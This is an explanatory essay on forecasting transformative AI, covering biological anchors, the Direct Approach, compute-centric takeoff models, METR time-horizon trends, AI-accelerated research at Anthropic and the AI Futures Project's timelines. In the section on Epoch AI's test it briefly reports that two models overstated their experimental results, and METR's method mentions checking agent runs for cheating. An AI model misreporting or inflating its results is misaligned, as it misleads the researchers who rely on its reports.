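In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020), then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, if researchers had two to five years to work out how to use that compute. Nobody could measure this amount, so Cotra compared it with six quantities from biology, the "anchors".

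Three of them start from the brain. Cotra estimated that a human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much. The training compute is then

FLOP per subjective second × seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is what a person experiences in one second, such as reading about four words. The middle term is the horizon length, which is how long the model has to run before it gets feedback on its performance. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for learning a profession. A scaling law gives the number of data points for a model with about 3 × 10^14 parameters. With 10^16 FLOP per second, a horizon of 32 seconds and roughly 3 × 10^13 data points, the total is 10^31 FLOP.

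Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon length. On one view, learning to predict what comes next accounts for nearly all the compute, because the concepts a model learns that way transfer to longer tasks. On another, 1% to 10% of the data has to consist of very long tasks, which then account for most of the compute. Cotra also tried a compromise in which a fixed share of the remaining data goes to each longer horizon in turn. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

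The other three anchors work differently:

- **Lifetime.** A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 32 years performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because models need far more data than children do.
- **Genome.** The model runs on as much compute as in the brain anchors, but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 750 million. Its horizon is several years.
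- **Evolution.** About 10^21 worm-like ancestors, each performing 10^4 FLOP/s for 10^16 seconds, add up to 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra then reduced the probability of small requirements, since some company would probably have met them already. Requirements below 10^23 FLOP, the compute used for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, got no probability, and the reduction shrank to zero at 10^27 FLOP. This moved the lifetime median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

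| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 methods) | Weight | Affordable in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2027 |
| Brain, horizon of about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% | 2034 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 2041 |
| Brain, horizon of about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2045 |
| Brain, horizon of about a year | 10^38 | 15% | 2059 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2071 |
| None of these is enough | higher | 10% | not this century |

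The weights are Cotra's judgement. The years come from a simplified version of Cotra's second step, which calculates when each amount of compute becomes affordable.

### When the compute becomes affordable

AlphaStar's training run cost about $1 million, at 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Cotra assumed that the number of FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* gives the spending assumptions as $1 billion for the most expensive run in 2025, doubling every two years until about 2040. Spending then stays at 1% of the largest economy's output, so it grows 3% a year.

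To estimate algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months. Researchers could optimise directly for that benchmark but not for transformative AI, so Cotra assumed slower progress, with a halving time of about 2.5 years.

On these assumptions, $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Methods are four times as efficient as in 2020, so this is equivalent to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 methods. Effective compute then grows 2.5× a year until 2040 and 1.8× a year afterwards.

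Cotra's full model uses a wide distribution for each anchor. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on the report, says the model gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, objected that Cotra's requirements span more than 20 orders of magnitude and that nobody can test them on past data. They derived a requirement from scaling laws instead. They reasoned that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model must be at least as competent. For example, if a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a model from another grandmaster, the model probably plays at grandmaster level, because most games are shorter.

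For text, the reducible loss (L − E in the Chinchilla formula) is the average evidence that each token of the model's writing gives an ideal judge. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence, which is odds of 9 to 1. That takes ln 9, or 2.2, units of evidence. One verdict in ten is wrong, so the average net evidence is 0.8 × 2.2 = 1.76, and

tokens needed = s × 1.76 / (L − E)

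where s is how many times slower a human judge is than the ideal one. Chinchilla's reducible loss was 0.156 under the 2024 refit, so an ideal judge would need 11 tokens. A human who is 53 times slower would need about 600.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* turned this into a date. Its target is AI that would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution if people deployed it widely, and its stand-in for that is writing scientific papers that experts can't tell from real ones. An internal poll gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the necessary length and a median of 53 for the slowdown. An average paper has about 5,600 tokens. With a slowdown of 53, the formula gives these requirements:

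| Length at which the judge can tell | Original Chinchilla constants (FLOP) | 2024 refit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 3 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 5,600 tokens | 2 × 10^31 | 2 × 10^29 |
| 21,000 tokens (middle of the range) | 10^35 | 3 × 10^32 |
| 222,000 tokens | 5 × 10^41 | 2 × 10^38 |

Barnett and Besiroglu call the result a soft upper bound, because a model can be competent without sounding human. Epoch AI allowed for this by moving every requirement two sevenths of the way towards 10^25 FLOP on a log scale, which turns 10^35 into about 10^32. It then projected spending and progress in hardware and algorithms, and got a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median of 2029, with an 80% range of 2025 to 2084. Epoch AI presents this forecast as an extrapolation, separate from its staff's overall views.

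### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept Cotra's distribution of requirements. He defined the target more narrowly, as AI that could readily perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year. Davidson's median requirement is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods. The simplified calculation above reaches this requirement in 2051, close to Cotra's median.

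Davidson also estimated that it would take 10^32 FLOP to train AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. That is four orders of magnitude less than the estimate for AI that could perform all of them, but the evidence for the size of this gap is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which suggests a gap of five orders of magnitude. Extrapolating "heroically", in Davidson's word, from the few IQ points that go with a slightly larger brain suggests a gap of two. Davidson considered any gap from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

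In this model, investors "wake up" once AI can readily do about 6% of tasks. Effective compute then grows about 5× a year while developers take a larger share of the world's chips, and about 2.5× a year after that. Crossing the gap takes roughly eight years at those rates. In Davidson's full model, AI also speeds up research and economic growth, which shortens the crossing to about three years and gives a median date of 2043.

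### A 2026 run in 2020 terms

Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If methods became 3× more efficient each year for six years, a run of 10^26 FLOP now would match a run with 2020 methods that used 3^6, or 729, times as much compute, about 7 × 10^28 FLOP. At 6× a year, it would match a run of about 5 × 10^30 FLOP. The next table shows how many times effective compute would have to multiply to meet each requirement.

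| Requirement | FLOP, 2020 methods | Still missing at 3× a year | Still missing at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 10^28 | passed | passed |
| Brain, 32 seconds | 10^31 | 140× | 2× |
| Davidson, 20% of tasks | 10^32 | 1,400× | 21× |
| Brain, 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 410,000× | 6,400× |
| Davidson, all tasks | 10^36 | 14 million× | 210,000× |
| Brain, one year | 10^38 | 1.4 billion× | 21 million× |

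The Direct Approach measures compute in terms of 2023 methods, so only three years of improvements in methods count, and the run is equivalent to 3 × 10^27 or 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The formula implies that a model trained with that much compute could write about 1,400 to 3,900 tokens, or two to six pages, before an expert could tell that the text wasn't written by a human. Epoch AI's central estimate of the compute required is about 10^32 FLOP, which is thousands of times higher.

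2026 systems can do more than these gaps suggest, including research-level mathematics. The systems that do this are probably small by Cotra's standards. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it performs about 10^12 FLOP per subjective second at human reading speed. Even a model with 450 billion, Nesov's guess for Claude Opus 4 models, would perform only 5 × 10^12. Cotra assumed 10^16, and 10^12 is about the level of a mouse by Cotra's figures.

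The economy has changed much less, and nothing on the scale of an industrial revolution has happened yet. Davidson estimated that AI able to do 20% of tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $105 billion in August 2026. Revenue lags behind what a model could do, so this doesn't show that AI is still well short of 20%.

The conversion to 2020 terms is too uncertain to show which requirement is closest, because any error in the yearly rate compounds six times. The run is equivalent to 2 × 10^27 FLOP at 1.6× a year, the lowest published estimate, and 10^32 FLOP at 10× a year, Anson Ho's guess for all training. That range extends from well below the lifetime anchor to Davidson's 20% milestone.

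The base year is also unclear. Cotra allowed researchers two to five years to design the run, so the requirement may already include some of the gains since 2020. Leaving out five of the six years of gains, at 3× a year, reduces the run's adjusted size to 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Other errors go the opposite way. Some methods save more compute in larger runs, so a factor measured on small models may be far too low at 10^31 FLOP. Post-training also raises capability. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4. By their estimate of the effect of compute, a developer using unchanged methods would need about 500 times as much compute to close that gap. OpenAI closed it in 29 months, almost certainly with far less than 500 times the training compute.

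### Do the anchors bear on the question?

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the anchors have no known relation to what AI will need. Brains and chips use each FLOP so differently that the brain's total may be no guide to the chip's. According to *Bio Anchors*, a summary of the dispute, Yudkowsky did suggest that the right figure for training lies somewhere between evolution, where blind chance eventually finds something good, and childhood, where an intelligent learner learns as much as it can from experience. New paradigms would move AI from the evolution end of this range towards the childhood end, so Cotra's method would probably overestimate the time left.

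In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful for setting limits. Cotra's case for the upper limit is good. By Cotra's estimate, all of AlphaStar's training took less compute than evolution used in one second. If evolution were an efficient guide, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. So evolution was wasteful, and its total compute is probably more than enough. But an upper limit that nobody reaches until the 2070s is little help in choosing between 2030 and 2050. Cotra based the lower limit on what companies had already failed to achieve, not on biology.

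### Are the ranges too wide to be useful?

The evolution anchor requires 10^13 times as much compute as the lifetime anchor. Because effective compute grows exponentially, the forecast dates for the two are only 44 years apart in the simplified calculation, and they would be 13 years apart if effective compute grew 10× a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, adds that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so using only the brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast.

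The Direct Approach also gives a wide range of requirements, from 3 × 10^28 to 5 × 10^41 FLOP when only the length of the text varies, and the slowdown is just as uncertain. Its advantage is that people could measure the slowdown. Barnett and Besiroglu propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time and recording when they are 90% sure who wrote it.

*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* quotes a 2020 review by the economist David Roodman, which objects mainly to Cotra's "ecumenical" approach. Cotra treated the anchors as rival hypotheses and mixed their distributions, so the result stays as wide as the disagreement between them. If the anchors were noisy measurements of one number, the standard method would weight each by its precision and give a narrower answer. The anchors seem more like rival hypotheses, because they rest on incompatible assumptions about how training works.

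### Does predicting text lead to long-run competence?

A model could imitate finished papers well without being able to carry out the months of failed attempts behind them. Most of its remaining loss reduction could also come from style, which has little to do with competence. Barnett and Besiroglu partly answer these objections by allowing the judge unlimited time and tools. Such a judge could run the code, check the results and notice if the model's work had stopped making sense. But the slowdown in Epoch AI's forecast came from staff guesses that no test supports.

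Models have become competent at long tasks with the help of RL, on top of a base model that learned by predicting text. That fits Cotra's short-horizon view better than the long-horizon one. The 2026 retrospective concludes instead that the anchor with a horizon of seconds must be wrong, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being human-level. This argument confuses two meanings of "horizon". Cotra's is the length of experience behind each training signal, and the retrospective's is the length of task the finished model can do. A model trained on short signals could do long tasks if its skills transfer, which is what the short-horizon view predicts. The anchor with a horizon of seconds also requires 10^31 FLOP, and a run of 10^26 FLOP falls short of this even at 6× a year.

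### The record since 2020

None of the three targets has been reached, so only the inputs can be checked. Cotra's assumptions about physical compute were fairly accurate. They imply a largest training run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest known run of that year, used 5 × 10^26. At least one critic had thought the assumed $1 billion budget for 2025 was too high.

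The forecasts were wrong mainly about algorithmic progress. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson both expected algorithmic efficiency to improve about 1.3× a year, while Epoch AI's later estimate is 3×. Combined with smaller errors elsewhere, this led them to expect effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, when it actually grew 10.7×. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model with the least research behind it. The forecaster Marius Hobbhahn had also pointed out, before the retrospective, that Cotra entered this rate as a single number instead of a range, which made the model overconfident. In her model, dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely had less than a 10% chance.

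The figure of 10.7× assumes that training compute grew 3.6× a year. For the best models since GPT-4, it grew about 1.6× a year. Multiplying that by efficiency gains of 3× a year gives 4.8×, not far above what Cotra and Davidson expected. Yet these models' abilities surprised people. Either efficiency has improved faster than 3× a year, or useful abilities need less compute than the anchors imply. The small size of current models suggests the second explanation, at least for mathematics and programming.

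In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's growth estimates into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030 instead of 2043. The date therefore depends heavily on the growth rates, but this result is not evidence for 2030, because the model still used a requirement of 10^36 FLOP, which is a guess. The Direct Approach started from a faster rate of algorithmic progress, 2.5× a year in computer vision, and its median of 2029 is still possible. That may be partly luck, because a different text length would have moved the median considerably, as the table of requirements shows.

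Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were probably too late. But the new paradigm he expected hasn't appeared, unless one counts reasoning models, and scaling has continued much as Cotra assumed.

Later forecasters have kept the structure of Cotra's model but no longer base it on biology. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that also estimates how much effective compute is needed for the level of AI it forecasts, but bases the estimate on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Cotra's own *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argues from the measured pace of progress at Anthropic and doesn't use the biological anchors.

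## Forecasting from capability trends and AI-driven research

Most forecasters now measure what current models can do, fit a trend, and extend it to the level of ability they care about, rather than estimating how much compute human-level AI needs. Compute is still the main driver of the trend, so they also have to decide how the trend would change if compute growth slowed. The newest forecasts add a second driver, AI that speeds up the research behind better models.

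### How METR measures time horizons

These forecasts rely most on METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length. For some tasks METR has only an expert's estimate.
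2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve of success against task length and finds where it crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and s sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks. With a horizon of 40 hours and an assumed s of 0.86, a model completes 80% of 8-hour tasks, 50% of week-long tasks and 23% of month-long ones (167 working hours).

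The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't show how much an agent's success varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks close to that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

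### The doubling times

The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) found faster growth in the most recent data. The latest figure comes from METR's November 2026 update, which *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises from press reports.

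| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3× |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5× |
| Latest figure, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10× |

OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a horizon of about a working week. The horizon doubled 4.4 times in those 17 months, or once every 3.8 months, though METR changed its tasks in between.

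Forecasters who trusted the older trend were too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR later warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable with those tasks. It added much longer tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

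Multiplying task length by the same factor can add very different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models had passed the easier range by April 2025, and their horizons have grown faster since then, so the speed-up looks even larger when measured in difficulty.

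RL is the most likely cause of the faster growth. Epoch AI found that two separate lines fit the horizons well, one for reasoning models and one for other models, and that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL used a sizeable share of compute and could no longer expand so quickly. The November figure does not show a slowdown yet.

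### Extrapolating to a month-long task

The time needed to reach a target horizon is

months = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

From a time horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, it takes 2.1 doublings to reach a month-long task. Reaching an 80% success rate on that task takes longer. If the 80% horizon is 8 hours, as in the example above, it takes 4.4 doublings.

| Month-long software tasks | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
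|---|---|---|
| 50% success | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| 80% success | January 2028 | April 2029 |

A model that reached this target would not yet be superhuman. METR compares it with skilled professionals who are new to the project, while a superhuman model would have to outperform the best people on projects they know well. METR's tasks also have clear goals that software can check. Across all valuable work, METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field where the horizon is a hundred times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, or two years at the fast rate and almost four at the slow one.

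Work that needs judgement seems to be one such field. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, met its standard for employees.

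### What happens if compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how the trend depends on compute. In their model, the horizon Y is a function F of effective compute, with C for training compute and A for the efficiency of methods:

Y = F(A × C)

Research raises A, and the only input to research is the compute used for experiments, E:

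dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency's percentage growth rate is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate is steady only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute, on a log scale.

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of R&D compute. Horizons and R&D compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model is possible only if F is a power law. The growth rate of the horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

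They tested the power law on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the methods stay the same and only compute changes. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation in log horizon within the families, and 95% after a correction for overtraining. They don't treat the result as decisive, because they inferred most of these horizons from other benchmarks and the largest models fell somewhat below the line.

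The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI then completes month-long tasks with 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. It reaches 80% success on these tasks seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer for the harder target because more of the progress towards it has to happen during the slow period.

The 2029 date already looks too late, because horizons have grown faster than the model predicts from compute. In the data used by Whitfill and colleagues, OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate. Horizons are now growing 10× a year, which under the model implies similar growth in R&D compute, but OpenAI's total computing power grew only about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025. RL seems to have given developers a longer horizon for the same compute. If that was a one-off gain, horizons could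 go back to growing in line with compute. On this model, slowing compute growth from 4× to 2.5× a year would lengthen the horizon doubling time from 3.6 months to 5.4.

The model also leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues did this deliberately, and note that it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself faster and faster without extra chips. In an appendix, they add human researchers and get the same result if research labour grows as fast as compute, but AI could make research labour grow much faster than that.

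### When AI does the research

A better model can write code, run experiments and suggest ideas for improving pre-training. If some of those ideas work, the next base model is better for the same compute, and after post-training it can do more of the research. This loop can run on a fixed stock of chips. Whether it speeds up depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes this with one number:

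r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is 1, doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency. In the simplest case, AI does all the research, experiments never delay it, and doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research the same chips can do. Each doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. That research is done twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. The table assumes, for illustration, that the first doubling takes four months.

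| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 25 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 40 months |
| 0.91 | 7% longer | 56 months |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 18 years |

People usually estimate r from past progress, some of which came from scale-dependent improvements that saved more compute as training runs grew. A loop running on a fixed set of chips wouldn't get those extra savings, so its true r would be lower than the estimate.

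Davidson accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare each model with its recent predecessor. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company records a gain of 3.3×. To remove the effect of scale, it should train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. Matching this model with 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a gain of 2.5×.

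On a log scale, the correction lowers r by about a quarter. If r is 1.5, it would stay above 1 and the loop would keep speeding up, but an r of 1.2 would drop to 0.91 and the loop would slow down. The correction is much larger if the measurement spans more years. In Davidson's other example, an improvement is worth 1.1× when developers find it and 4× after training runs have grown a thousandfold, so nearly all of the measured gain comes from scale. Companies have the data to settle this, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

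### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

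The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also have made the later rise look bigger.

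The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

People who see only released models can miss the change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public scores also fit a single jump when Anthropic announced Mythos, with no lasting change. The unreleased models make that explanation much less likely.

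METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was the biggest factor. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

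Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, especially on the 80% figure. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

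### Why a doubled pace needs much faster researchers

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. The argument has three steps:

1. AI research assistants improve the efficiency of methods but don't add training compute. If efficiency supplies half of the growth in effective compute, it has to grow three times as fast to double the total. If it supplies two thirds, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI caused, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
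2. Research needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to be 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace for months takes more and more help, perhaps 10 times the original labour by now.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. That agrees with Cotra's figure, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji.

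An earlier calculation by METR (2026), from July, gives a much lower number. If Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code and had spent half their time coding before AI, the same kind of formula gives 8^0.5, or 2.8 times as much research. That assumes AI doesn't help with anything else and that the new code is as good as the old. So Cotra's tenfold figure requires either much better models since July or a great deal of help with work other than coding.

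Cotra also thinks Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company's private central estimate was just below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

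### Evidence from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI

Google DeepMind reported a different experience in October 2026, which Decrypt covered in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index kept rising at the same rate as before. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

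The two companies may differ in how much they use AI and in what limits their progress. But Google's result shows that a company can automate most of its coding without progressing noticeably faster. It is also a reason not to apply Anthropic's factor of two to the whole industry, for which METR's factor of 1.4 is the better guide.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI gave models the harder task of inventing a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method.

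This doesn't contradict METR, because Anthropic's speed-up comes mainly from AI that helps people, while Epoch AI tested models working alone. A model that runs experiments quickly can be very useful to a researcher who knows which ones to run. But the loop in Davidson's model starts only once AI can also choose the experiments, and Epoch AI's test suggests that models released before autumn 2026 couldn't choose them well.

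### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project has combined time horizons, compute and AI-driven research in a series of forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Its forecasts use these milestones:

- Automated Coder: the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
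- Superhuman AI Researcher: the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks.

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | From full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027 |
| December 2025 | Full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than in the *AI 2027* model |
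| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 (50%, Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 (likely, all the forecasters), Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 (35% to 65%) |

*AI 2027* was a scenario, and its authors said it ran faster than their median forecasts. One group of co-authors, FutureSearch (2025), disagreed more strongly, having predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the others expected.

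The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the dates later, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before AI could do all the coding. The forecasters choose the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, convert it into effective compute, and project when developers will have that much. Slower growth in compute therefore delays every milestone in the model.

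By April 2026, the forecast dates were getting earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone makes the date six months earlier.

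The required horizon is little more than a guess. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls this a huge weakness and says that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. It also notes strong disagreement about whether each doubling should take less effective compute than the one before. The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, which is closer to what the milestone means but often relies on engineers' self-reports.

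The latest forecast, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responds mainly to METR's assessment. They take it to mean that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a log scale, the factor is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November 2026. They then tried several ways of dating the Superhuman AI Researcher:

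| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speed-up that comes with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the cases that match a factor of 1.7 now | February 2027 |

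The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them depend on METR's assessment or on data about Anthropic. With METR's estimate for all developers (1.4), AI's contribution would be about 1.3 instead of 1.7, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would undermine the main conclusions. They couldn't determine why their earlier model had been wrong. Their dates also assume that developers don't deliberately slow down.

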